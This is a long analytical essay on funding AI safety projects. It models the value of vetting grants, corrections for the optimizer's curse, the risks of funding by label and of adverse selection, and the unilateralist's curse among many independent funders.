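Vetting is valuable when money is scarce because it ranks projects, whether or not any of them do harm. When money is abundant, ranking no longer matters, so vetting is valuable only because it can exclude harmful projects. In the example pool, refusing two good projects loses 40 units of value, and refusing 21 harmful ones prevents 21 times the harm each would have done. Vetting is therefore worthwhile if each harmful project would do more than about 1.9 units of harm. *Components of Portfolio Value of Information* similarly separates the value of prioritising business projects better from the value of being able to exclude some.

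"Abundant" has to mean that the money has no better use, not just that there is a lot of it. A donor with billions of dollars of AI shares still has other things to spend them on. If each grant could do 1 unit of good in another field, funding the whole harmless pool would give up 100 units to gain 200, a net gain of 100. Funding only the evaluator's 35 would give up 35 to gain 160, a net gain of 125, so vetting is again the better choice.

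Even so, wealth from the AI companies may make funding for AI safety less scarce, and that would change what evaluators should look for. Suppose the evaluator of the original pool looked only for harm, rather than for the best projects, and refused only the same 21 harmful projects. A funder who could afford the rest would do 200 − 45 = 155 units of good, compared with 115 before. This may be too optimistic, because an evaluator looking for harm will also wrongly flag some good projects. But a funder with plenty of money should be less concerned with avoiding projects that fail than a poorer one would be, and more concerned with avoiding those that do harm.

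### A general formula

The example pool has only three kinds of project. A formula lets us consider other spreads of value and other evaluators. Suppose the values of projects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *d*, so about two thirds of projects fall within *d* of the mean. The evaluator's judgments of projects have a correlation *r* with their true values, where 0 means the judgments are no guide and 1 means they are perfect.

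After vetting, the funder has a best estimate of each project's value. These estimates also follow a bell curve with mean *m*, but a narrower one, because an imperfect evaluator can detect only part of the real difference between projects. Their standard deviation is *s* = *r* × *d*. The funder pays for every project whose estimate is above zero and refuses the rest. The average value per project considered is then

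value with vetting = *m* × Φ(*m*/*s*) + *s* × φ(*m*/*s*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below *x*, and φ(*x*) is the height of the curve at *x*. The funder accepts a share Φ(*m*/*s*) of projects, so the first term of the formula is what the funder would get by funding the same number of projects at random. The second term is the gain from choosing which projects to fund. Without vetting, the funder can only fund the whole pool or none of it, so the value is *m* or zero, whichever is larger.

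With *m* = 1, *d* = 3 and *r* = 0.6, *s* is 1.8. The funder accepts 71% of projects and gets 1.33 units per project considered, so vetting adds 0.33. If *d* is 10 instead, *s* is 6, and the funder accepts 57% and gets 2.93 units, so vetting adds 1.93. The average project and the evaluator's correlation with the truth are the same in both cases, but the wider pool has more and worse bad projects to avoid.

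A high average makes vetting less useful. If *m* were 10 and *d* were also 10, the same evaluator would add only 0.12, because few projects would be bad enough to refuse. Vetting adds most when the average is close to zero, which is roughly the situation of a funder who doesn't know whether a type of AI governance work helps or harms.

The values of real projects probably don't follow a bell curve, and those in the example pool certainly don't. The pool's standard deviation is about 6.9, and the evaluator's yes-or-no verdicts have a correlation of only about 0.30 with the true values. With those numbers, the formula gives 1.09 units per project, close to the true figure of 1.15. It won't always be this close, especially if a few projects are vastly better or worse than the rest, but it can be useful even when the values don't follow a perfect bell curve.

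The same formula can help a technology company decide which product changes to make. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, applied the formula to tests at Netflix, where most ideas have effects near zero. Companies often launch a change only if a result as good as the one they observed would occur by luck less than 5% of the time. In the paper's simulations, that rule could lose nearly 80% of the possible gains, compared with launching every change that looked beneficial on balance. For one Netflix programme, the 5% rule made sense only if the company counted losses about 60 times as heavily as gains, or if changes were expensive to implement.

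An AI safety funder has better reasons to be strict than Netflix, which can presumably undo most bad changes. But a funder who demands near-proof that a project is safe will refuse many good ones. If a project's estimated value already includes its possible harm, demanding a further margin counts the harm twice, unless the funder has reason to distrust the estimate.

### Vetting compared with a better cause

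A donor without an evaluator can still choose a better cause. With *m* = 1, moving to a cause where the average project is worth twice as much adds 1 unit per project. With *r* = 0.6, vetting adds less than this when *d* is 3, the same when *d* is about 6, and more when *d* is 10. With *d* = 10, vetting adds more than changing cause if *r* is above about 0.36. So whether vetting is worth more than choosing a better cause depends on how much projects differ and how well the evaluator can tell them apart.

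A donor can also do both:

| Value per project considered | No vetting | Vetting, *d* = 3 | Vetting, *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause with mean 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.93 |
| Cause with mean 2 | 2.00 | 2.12 | 3.53 |

When the spread is wide and a donor already has an evaluator, doubling the mean is worth only 0.6 units instead of 1. Part of the benefit of a better cause is that it contains fewer bad projects, and the evaluator was already rejecting many of those.

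The table assumes that projects in the better cause are each 1 unit better and vary as much as those in the other cause. But one cause is often better than another because the problem is more important, which makes the harmful projects worse as well as the good ones better. If every effect doubles, *d* doubles along with *m*, and so does the value of vetting. For a donor who started with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected result with vetting would rise from 2.93 to 5.85, and the evaluator's contribution from 1.93 to 3.85.

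These figures are for a donor who can afford every project worth funding. If the donor can fund only one project in ten, each grant made without vetting does 1 unit of good on average, or 2 in the better cause. With vetting, the donor can fund the top tenth of projects, which average about 4.2 units each even when the spread *d* is only 3. At that spread, vetting therefore does more good than doubling the mean, though it would do less if money were abundant.

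When causes differ greatly in value, as AI safety and a local opera house do, a donor should choose the cause before vetting projects, because that choice determines which projects the evaluator can consider. If one cause is 100 times as good as another, no evaluator can make up the difference. For projects with a mean value of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, even a perfect evaluator would raise the value only to about 4.5. The argument for choosing the cause first is less persuasive when the causes are within a factor of two or three of each other, or when estimates of their averages are mostly guesswork. Ord's health data suggest that differences within a cause can also be large.

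The objection also depends on the best cause being the same with or without an evaluator. A donor might be choosing between a steady cause, whose projects have a mean value of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a volatile one, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10. A donor who can't vet projects should choose the steady cause and get 2 units per project. With an evaluator whose *r* is 0.6, the steady cause is still worth 2, because the evaluator would reject almost none of its projects, but the volatile one is worth 2.93. Even a cause whose average project does 1 unit of harm would be worth 1.93 with this evaluator if its standard deviation were 10, though a donor without an evaluator should stay out of it.

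Similarly, Sudijono and colleagues found that a company's testing programme can become more valuable when its ideas vary more in quality, even if the average idea gets worse. They also calculated that the best way to divide 250 million test users among three Netflix programmes with different averages and spreads was 112, 89 and 49 million, because each programme gained less from additional users as it grew. A large donor may likewise do better to divide evaluators' time among several causes than to put it all into one. However, Netflix could estimate its averages and spreads from past tests, and AI safety funders have nothing comparable.

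A donor choosing between causes should compare the average value of their projects only if the donor will fund projects without vetting them. Otherwise the donor should compare what each cause would be worth after vetting, which also means guessing how much projects vary in value and how accurately an evaluator can judge them. AI safety projects may vary unusually widely in value, which would make vetting more useful, but they may also be unusually hard to judge accurately, which would make it less useful.

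### Why the best-looking projects disappoint

When an evaluator scores projects, those with the highest scores tend to do worse than predicted, even if the evaluator is honest and the scores are right on average. A project can rank highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrated it, so the top of the list contains more than its share of overrated projects. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

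Their simplest example has three options that are all truly worth zero. The estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will be disappointed by that amount on average. With ten options, the average disappointment grows to 1.54.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the same thing happens when the options differ. The chosen option is the one with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. Its error (the estimate minus the true value) is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's error. Since the latter averages zero, the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

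The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, but by less than Smith and Winkler first thought. In 2007 they corrected a mistake in their simulation that had made the disappointment look too small. If the three options are truly worth −1, 0 and +1, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

The choice itself may be sensible, but the decision maker is wrong about what to expect from it, as Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse*. If an evaluator knows equally much about every project, the one with the highest score is still the best bet. But a funder deciding whether to accept a project at all, or how much to pay for it, also needs the expected value to be right.

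The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average of its pool:

adjusted estimate = average + *w* × (raw estimate − average)

*w* = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

If the errors are as widely spread as the true values, *w* is one half, and the funder should expect a project to differ from the average by half as much as the evaluator reports. When the errors are unrelated to the true values, *w* also equals *r*², so an evaluator with *r* = 0.6 has a *w* of 0.36. If this evaluator gives a project a raw score of 21 in a pool with an average of 1, the funder should expect 1 + 0.36 × 20 = 8.2 units, which may still make the project the best on the list.

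The adjustment can also change a decision. Suppose the average project in some area does 2 units of harm, and the same evaluator gives one of them a score of +3. The adjusted estimate is −2 + 0.36 × 5 = −0.2, so the funder should refuse it. If the area's average were positive, the funder should, by the same calculation, accept some projects with slightly negative scores. The funder's opinion of the whole area therefore matters most for borderline projects, and an evaluator who considers each application in isolation will get some of them wrong.

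Shrinking estimates matters more when the evaluator knows much less about some projects than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the programmes and 200 for the other, "speculative" half, which were no better or worse on average. An evaluator who picked the programme with the highest estimate chose a speculative one 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring all the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives.

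With the adjustment, *w* is 0.8 for the well-understood programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative programme needs an estimate four times as high to match a well-understood one. The evaluator then chose a well-understood programme about 90% of the time and did better than under either simple rule.

An AI safety funder might compare a test of one model's safeguards with a plan to change how governments think about AI. The plan will often have a higher raw estimate, but a much less reliable one. The plan may still be the better choice, because its true effects could be much larger. In the simulation, both kinds of programme had the same spread of true effects. If the plan's true effects and errors are both ten times as widely spread as the test's, *w* is the same for both projects.

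To make this adjustment, a funder has to estimate the spread of the true values and the spread of the errors. Nobody can observe the true values, and the errors can't be calculated without them. titotal points out that the errors may also be correlated, and that further investigation may already have removed some of them. For reasons like these, GiveWell does not apply a general correction for the curse. It does shrink some individual estimates heavily. For example, it multiplies the effect of deworming by 0.13 because so much of the evidence comes from one experiment. titotal wasn't fully convinced that adjusting programmes one at a time corrects for the effect of choosing among them.

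Using a *w* of 1 assumes that the evaluator makes no errors, so the difficulty of finding the right *w* is a poor reason to use 1. Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and Salo (2014), in *Optimal strategies for selecting project portfolios using uncertain value estimates*, found that adjusting estimates in this general way makes a set of chosen projects more valuable and removes the expected gap between forecast and result. Their proof assumes that the funder describes the uncertainty correctly. The benefit will be smaller with a rough guess, but for most AI safety proposals 0.3 is likely to be closer to the right *w* than 1 is.

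### When an investigation costs more than it gains

Vetting adds 0.65 units per project considered in the example pool, so investigating a project is worthwhile if the evaluator could not do more than 0.65 units of good elsewhere in the same time. If the evaluator could instead spend a week recruiting a founder for a new organisation, which is worth 1 unit on average, investigating one project a week would lose 0.35 units and investigating two would gain 0.3. Vetting also adds less if refused projects find money elsewhere, and only about 0.33 units per project if other funders would pay for half of them.

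In an example from Bickel (2008), *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, an oil company expects a well to be worth $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million. It can pay $2 million for a seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. Perfect information would be worth almost $4 million, but the survey is worth only about $0.8 million, much less than half as much. The company already has good reason to drill, and the results will seldom be bad enough to change its mind. The survey would need a correlation of more than 0.7 to be worth $2 million. If the company is averse to risk, the survey's value rises to about $1.3 million, which is still less than its price.

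A funder can make the same mistake with a proposal it already likes. The evaluator may learn a lot by reading more of the applicants' papers, but if that doesn't make a refusal any more likely, it adds nothing to the decision.

The first few hours of an investigation can be almost worthless, because a weak signal rarely changes a decision. With *m* = 1 and *d* = 3, an evaluator with *r* = 0.15 adds about 0.002 units per project, one with *r* = 0.3 adds 0.06, and one with *r* = 0.6 adds 0.33. Sudijono and colleagues describe the same pattern in product tests, where the return on additional evidence grows at first and later levels off.

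This affects whether an evaluator should look briefly at many projects or closely at a few. Suppose a quick look gives *r* = 0.15, and a full investigation gives *r* = 0.6 but takes ten times as long. When *d* is 3, ten quick looks add 0.02 units in total and one full investigation adds 0.33. When *d* is 10, ten quick looks add about 2.3 and one full investigation adds 1.9. Quick looks do better when the spread is wide because even a weak signal will sometimes reveal a project that is bad enough to matter.

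In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) found that a company's best testing strategy also depends on where its gains come from. If they come mostly from rare, large successes, the company should run small tests on many ideas, because small tests can be enough to detect those successes. A funder should be careful about applying this to harm. A small test can detect a huge increase in sales because the increase happens during the test. The harm from an AI safety project may come years later and depend on what companies and governments do in the meantime, so a quick look could easily miss it, however large it is.

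Evaluators can take a first look at every project, then re-examine those where more information could change the decision. Suppose a second look would move the funder's estimate up or down by about 4 units (one standard deviation). If the current estimate is +1, the second look is worth about 1.1 units. If it is +8, the second look is worth only 0.03 units, because the estimate would have to fall by two standard deviations before the funder refused. Vilkkumaa and her colleagues found that choosing well which projects to re-evaluate can yield much more value for the same total spending.

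A grant's size is only a rough guide to how much investigation it deserves. A $50,000 advocacy campaign could do more damage than a $5 million computer purchase. The value of another week of investigation depends on how likely it is to change the decision, so Coefficient Giving's shorter investigations could be right even for very large grants if the staff already know the grantees well.

### When evaluators can't judge the sign

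All of this depends on *r* being above zero, which someone could reasonably doubt for AI safety projects. An evaluator with Muehlhauser's doubts about regulation might know a great deal about an applicant and still have no idea whether the project's success would help. As *r* falls to zero, the formula gives *m* or zero, which is what the funder would get without vetting.

If the spread is wide, a low *r* is much better than an *r* of zero. With *m* = 1 and *d* = 10, vetting adds 1.93 units when *r* is 0.6, 0.40 when it is 0.2, and 0.08 when it is 0.1. An evaluator who is only slightly better than chance could still be worth employing, but a donor who could double the mean by moving to another cause would do better to move.

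Some evaluators are good at predicting whether a project will achieve its aims but bad at judging whether the aims are good. Suppose such an evaluator accepts 80% of the projects in the example pool that would have any effect, good or harmful, and 30% of those that would have none. The accepted projects do 8 × 20 = 160 units of good and 24 × 5 = 120 units of harm, for a net 40 units of good. Funding every project would have done a net 50. A funder who can afford every project would therefore do better without this evaluator, even though the evaluator is good at spotting capable people.

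The same evaluator would still be useful to a funder with little money. The 50 accepted projects do 40 units of good, while 50 picked at random would do only 25. But the funder would be paying for 24 harmful projects instead of the 15 expected from a random choice. Asking whether applicants are competent is a normal part of grantmaking and works well enough in most kinds of charity. In AI safety, it needs to be combined with a separate judgment about what happens if they succeed, as in Richardson's doubts about the Epoch benchmark.

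Evaluators may also share a mistake about the whole field, such as believing that more AI safety researchers always make AI safer. Such a mistake can leave the ranking of projects unchanged but put the line between good and harmful ones in the wrong place. Suppose a funder believes that *m* is 1, but every project is 3 units worse than anyone thinks, so the true mean is −2. The spread is 3, and the evaluator's *r* is still 0.6. A funder with abundant money still accepts 71% of the projects, does about 1.1 units of harm with each on average, and would have done better to leave most of the money unspent. A funder with the same evaluator and the same mistaken belief, but who can afford only the top tenth, does about 1.2 units of good with each on average.

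## Theory and cases: giving to anything called AI safety

A donor without an evaluator can still fund by label, which means giving to projects because they are AI safety projects, without judging each one. In the example pool (ten projects worth +20 each, sixty worth nothing and thirty worth −5), this does an average of half a unit of good per project, which is better than keeping the money. But that average is for the projects that first applied. By the time a new donor arrives, the money available may have attracted applicants who relabel other work as AI safety, and earlier funders may have already funded the best projects.

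### Why money follows the label

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI safety money is given this way, but the conditions for it exist. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its share donation programme, and that the company adds three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee pledges. A longer-serving engineer who pledges $1 million of shares can therefore generate $4 million in donations. Expert advice is scarce. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving had three people investigating technical AI safety grants, and one of its staff estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world were doing serious evaluation of AI safety grants.

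Donors and institutions also tend to choose a cause, and often a sum, before they see any projects. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* announced that the funder expected to spend about $40 million in five months, and it invited people who had "barely thought about" the listed topics. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 of credits for the company's own model-training service, and its list of topics is deliberately incomplete. Both funders presumably read the applications before they pay, rather than funding anything labelled AI safety. But a funder that has announced a cause, a sum and a deadline will find it harder to refuse the last few applicants.

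New donors may feel pressure to give quickly. Pollard quotes a historian of philanthropy, Benjamin Soskis, who thinks the sense of "extreme peril" around AI should make these donors act more urgently than earlier tycoons did. Some may also worry that their shares will collapse. Chen asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One of them passed on Claude's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher.

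A donor who fears a crash has good reason to sell shares quickly but little reason to rush the choice of projects, because they can give the shares to a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose spending the donor directs), have the fund sell them, and choose projects later. These accounts have no annual payout requirement, so the donor may never choose. In any given year, more than a third of them make no grants. Fear that dangerous AI will arrive soon is a better reason to choose quickly, but if it does arrive soon, a harmful grant would also do more damage.

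Applicants respond to what funders want. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several donors can share evaluators, describes people applying to dozens of funders, reframing the project for each and pitching it aggressively. Its operators have a reason to stress the problem because they are offering a remedy, but most people who have applied for grants will recognise the description. Newcomers who call their work AI safety to get funding would only waste money if their projects were harmless. But if each did 5 units of harm, ten of them would cancel the 50 units of good that the whole example pool does.

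### Safety work that mainly tracks capability

The best evidence that the label "AI safety" can mislead comes from benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether tests presented as measures of safety measure anything other than how capable a model is. They ran 26 chat models through a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then gave each model a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and −1 the reverse. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

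| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | material for research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | resistance to common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | resistance to prompts that defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
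| Biosecurity questions | lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model and report the result as progress on truthfulness. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and list the wish to appeal to grantmakers as one of its causes. They offer no data on grants, so it is unknown how often applicants do this.

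A high correlation doesn't make the work harmful. It may mean that a real safety problem shrinks as models improve, in which case a grant to solve it adds little because companies will improve the models anyway. If researchers compare two methods on the same model, even a test like TruthfulQA may detect a real gain. Ren and colleagues reply that people forget such precautions once a test becomes popular.

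For a donor, the more useful finding is that it was hard to guess which tests would fail. Two standard measures of whether a model is appropriately confident had correlations with accuracy of 0.96 and 0.20 on the same questions. A donor cannot spot a difference like that from a proposal's title alone.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later study of tests of AI agents, found mixed results using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' behaviour and says which are unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models with usable results. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored best among 18 models on a test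 of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but was the worst at recognising harmless records. It may have looked safe on the harmful-task test partly because it is bad at finishing tasks.

By contrast, *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose dangerous actions and found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between safety and general capability. So some safety work does measure something other than capability. All these models are well behind the current ones, and the exact correlations may have changed.

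### What the first funder leaves behind

Even if every applicant labels their project honestly, a donor who arrives late chooses from a different pool. Suppose the evaluator from the worked example, who accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of the rest, has already reviewed the pool, and a funder has paid for every project accepted.

| Kind of project | Applied | Funded first | Left over | Value of those left |
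|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (+20) | 10 | 8 | 2 | +40 |
| No effect (0) | 60 | 18 | 42 | 0 |
| Harmful (−5) | 30 | 9 | 21 | −105 |
| Whole pool | 100 | 35 | 65 | −65 |

The 65 remaining projects are worth −65 units in total, an average of −1 each, compared with +0.5 across all the projects that first applied. This is adverse selection, in which the projects still unfunded are worse than average because other funders have already taken the good ones. If a late donor funds all 65, the two funders together do 115 − 65 = 50 units of good. They would have done the same by funding everything from the start, so the first funder's vetting has achieved nothing.

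If a late donor hires an evaluator who is as accurate as the first one and makes independent mistakes, the donor can expect to fund 1.6 good projects and 6.3 harmful ones, for a total of 32 − 31.5 = +0.5 units. That is far better than −65, but only slightly better than keeping the money.

The harm arises only because some projects in the pool are harmful. If the thirty bad projects achieved nothing, the leftovers would be worth +40, or about 0.6 each instead of the original 2. Adverse selection would then make late giving less effective, as it does in ordinary charity, but not harmful.

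### What later funders did not know

A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund has published anonymised examples of applications that the fund or another established funder turned down. Many of these projects later got money from someone else.

In one case an academic proposed what looked like a new line of safety research. Nobody at the fund knew the field, so the grantmaker found a scientist in a neighbouring one, who explained that the idea was already commonly studied there. Another application had plenty of buzzwords and some endorsements, but after careful reading the fund's staff could not tell how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research. Other applicants had produced nothing with an earlier grant and had not explained why. In a few cases the concern was about a person. Either another funder reported serious doubts about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field,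 or the grantmaker looked into rumours and found credible evidence of misconduct, such as faked data.

A later donor reading the same proposals would have seen almost none of this. Some donors said they had paid for a project because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would fund it and thought they could do so faster. They didn't know that the fund had already rejected several of those projects.

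The fund had reasons for keeping quiet. Some of its information came in confidence. Writing up a refusal takes time, and publishing it can look like an attack on someone with less power. Applicants might stop applying if a failed application could damage their reputation. The grantmaker also worried that other funders would treat a subjective judgment as a fact and copy it. Often nobody asked, and rejected applicants had little reason to mention the rejection.

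The examples don't show how common any of this is, because the grantmaker picked them partly to illustrate the risk of harm. The grantmaker usually refused projects because the expected results did not justify the cost. The grantmaker also warned against assuming that every unfunded project was rejected, and described a mistake on the side of caution. The grantmaker was still looking into concerns about an applicant's history when another funder paid for the project, apparently without making the same checks. As far as the grantmaker could later tell, none of the worries came true, so more caution would have deprived the field of a reasonable project.

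### When the label is good enough

Funding by label costs almost nothing to run, so it can do better than vetting when investigations are expensive or nearly all the projects are good. It can also reach people whom evaluators would miss. Grantmakers rely heavily on the opinions of people they trust, which puts applicants unknown to those people at a disadvantage. Open Philanthropy noted in its call for proposals that many researchers had moved into safety from other fields and done valuable work. A donor who funds strangers will support some people like this early, but will also fund others whom a few phone calls would have ruled out.

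The arithmetic of adverse selection also assumes that the first funder examined every project and judged them well. If it had examined fewer than about 43 of the 100 projects, the leftovers would still have a positive total value. If it had examined them all but found only four of the ten good ones, while making the same decisions about the rest, the leftovers would be worth 6 × 20 − 21 × 5 = +15.

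Some evidence suggests that the established funders have missed good projects. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its staff and increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and one of its grantmakers judged that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. Presumably many of those projects, or others like them, would have been worth funding earlier. Its main donor has also avoided some categories of work for reasons unrelated to their quality, including many right-leaning and non-American think tanks, and as a private foundation it can't pay for political campaigns. A project in one of those categories may be unfunded simply because the biggest funder couldn't fund it.

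Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of staff had held back its spending. But when his team looked for projects it had missed, it was somewhat surprised to find so few excellent ones that were ready to start. Both accounts could be right if many decent projects were waiting for money but very few outstanding ones were. In that case, a donor choosing among projects that other funders have passed over should not expect to find many outstanding ones. Whether those projects are worth funding at all depends on how many of them are harmful, which nobody has counted.

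A donor can avoid most of this by giving to a fund that vets projects. The donor still chooses by cause, but someone reads each application before the money reaches a project. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a conversation between the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, argues that wealthy donors should consider handing much of their giving to others. On Lightcone Commons, a donor can delegate to chosen evaluators for a 5% fee. In the example pool, that fee would reduce the good done per project's worth of money from about 3.3 units to 3.1. This is a small loss if the evaluators are as accurate as the example assumes and no other funder has already picked projects from the pool.

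The donor does have to judge the fund. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons receive 2% of what donors allocate to them, so an evaluator who advised donors to keep their money would presumably earn nothing.

### What funders would need to tell one another

A simple list of rejected projects would remove most of the harm. Suppose there are two pools like the one in the example, and the first funder has examined only one of them. A late donor then faces 165 unfunded projects: 100 that nobody has examined, worth +50 in total, and 65 rejects, worth −65. Funding them all because they are labeled AI safety does 15 units of net harm. If the donor knows which projects were rejected and skips them, funding the rest does 50 units of good, without the donor having to evaluate any projects.

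But if funders share only their verdicts and each defers to the last, nobody will ever fund the two excellent projects among the 65 rejects. Funders would do better to share their reasons too. "We expect this to do harm" should worry everyone, while "not worth our money" may not matter to a richer donor, and "outside our remit" shouldn't count against a project at all. Suppose the first funder's notes correctly marked 14 of the 21 harmful rejects as dangerous and no others. The remaining 51 would be worth 40 − 35 = +5, so a donor who funded them all without further vetting would do slightly more good than harm. The evaluator in the example could not write such notes, because it can't tell harmful projects from useless ones.

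Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, draws on public sources, so a donor can use it to see who has received money but not who has been refused it. Lightcone Commons lets funders see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit anything. The Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy compared notes fairly regularly for about a year, but data protection made this difficult for most applications. Checking also takes time. Someone at Manifund estimated that it had consulted other funders on only two of its first 20 or so grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them.

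Private exchanges between funders carry risks too. One critic in the discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's examples argued that faked data should be called out publicly, but that funders should not pass along an acquaintance's low opinion of someone's research at all. Another reader was uncomfortable with funders telling one another things they would not tell the applicant. These are fair objections to gossip about people, but much weaker objections to telling another funder, with the applicant's consent, that an application was refused and broadly why. A late donor can start by asking applicants who else has turned them down and whether those funders may talk freely. Some applicants won't know why they were refused, since the Long-Term Future Fund seldom gives detailed reasons, but the donor will at least know which funders to ask.

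## Theory: many funders who decide independently

If funders don't ask applicants who else has refused them, a project can go from one funder to the next until somebody pays. Even if every funder is careful and most refuse, one yes is enough to launch the project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse is that the more well-meaning actors can each launch a harmful project alone, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge it and do so.

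One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The result would have been the same however many other landowners had considered the idea and rejected it.

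### How the risk grows with the number of funders

Suppose *N* funders consider a project whose true value is *V*, which is negative. Each funder's estimate is *V* plus an error. The errors are independent, average zero, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A funder pays if its estimate is above zero, so it makes a mistake only if its error is larger than −*V*. The chance of that is *p* = 1 − Φ(−*V*), where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. All *N* funders avoid the mistake with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so

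chance that somebody funds the project = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the true value is −1, *p* is about 16%.

| Number of funders | True value −1 | True value −2 | True value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 60% | 5% |

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. As the number of funders grows, the average of their estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate, which determines whether the project is funded, gets further from it. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates an item tends to win it and pay too much.

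In the right-hand column, even forty funders seldom launch a project that is very harmful compared with the size of their errors. But the errors probably grow with the stakes. If a plan to change how governments think about AI has a true value of −10, and the funders' errors have a standard deviation of 10, its chances of being launched are those in the column for −1.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles thirteen main funders in the field, but more than thirteen people can approve a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund alone has about 40 "Speculators", each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants. A quick grant also guarantees that the fund will consider the project for a larger grant, and over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a quick grant. Projects have therefore usually reached evaluation through one Speculator's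 approval. Lightcone Commons invites "direct grantors" to make immediate grants on their own judgment, and Manifund's regrantors do the same.

### Ten evaluators and the example pool

In the example pool, one evaluator who accepts 80% of the good projects and 30% of the others raises the total from 50 units to 115. If several funders each employ an equally accurate evaluator who makes independent mistakes, and any funder can fund a project alone, the total is 115.5 units with two funders, 100 with three, 75 with five, and 54 with ten. The total with ten funders, about 0.54 units per project, is close to the 50 units produced without any vetting.

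The good projects run out before the harmful ones. On average, the first two funders accept 9.6 of the ten good projects, so the third adds only about a third of a good project, worth 6.4 units. It also accepts 4.4 of the remaining harmful projects, which do 22 units of harm. This is adverse selection again, and it gets worse with each additional funder.

If the thirty bad projects did no harm, ten funders would do 200 units of good and one would do 160. Ten uncoordinated funders are better than one as long as each bad project does less than about 2 units of harm, which is a tenth of the good that a good project does. The argument for restraint therefore depends on how harmful the bad projects are.

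### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should reduce their willingness to do so by just enough to cancel the curse. They discuss several ways of doing this, which the table applies to five funders in the bell-curve model, with one project truly worth −1 and another truly worth +1.

| How the five funders decide | Chance of funding the project worth −1 | Chance of funding the project worth +1 |
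|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | almost 100% |
| Each acts alone, but with a higher bar | 8% | 95% |
| One of them decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Averaging works best because the funders' errors partly cancel. The average of five estimates has an error of 0.45, compared with 1 for each estimate. In practice, sharing everything they know can be slow and expensive for funders, and they may not know who else is considering the project. Sometimes the information is itself dangerous. Funders may also still disagree after a full discussion.

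A vote needs less communication, since each funder reports only a yes or a no. Funders who can't hold a real vote can imagine one, and fund the project only if they believe that most of those able to fund it would agree. This works less well when enthusiasts overestimate how many others share their opinion, as they probably do.

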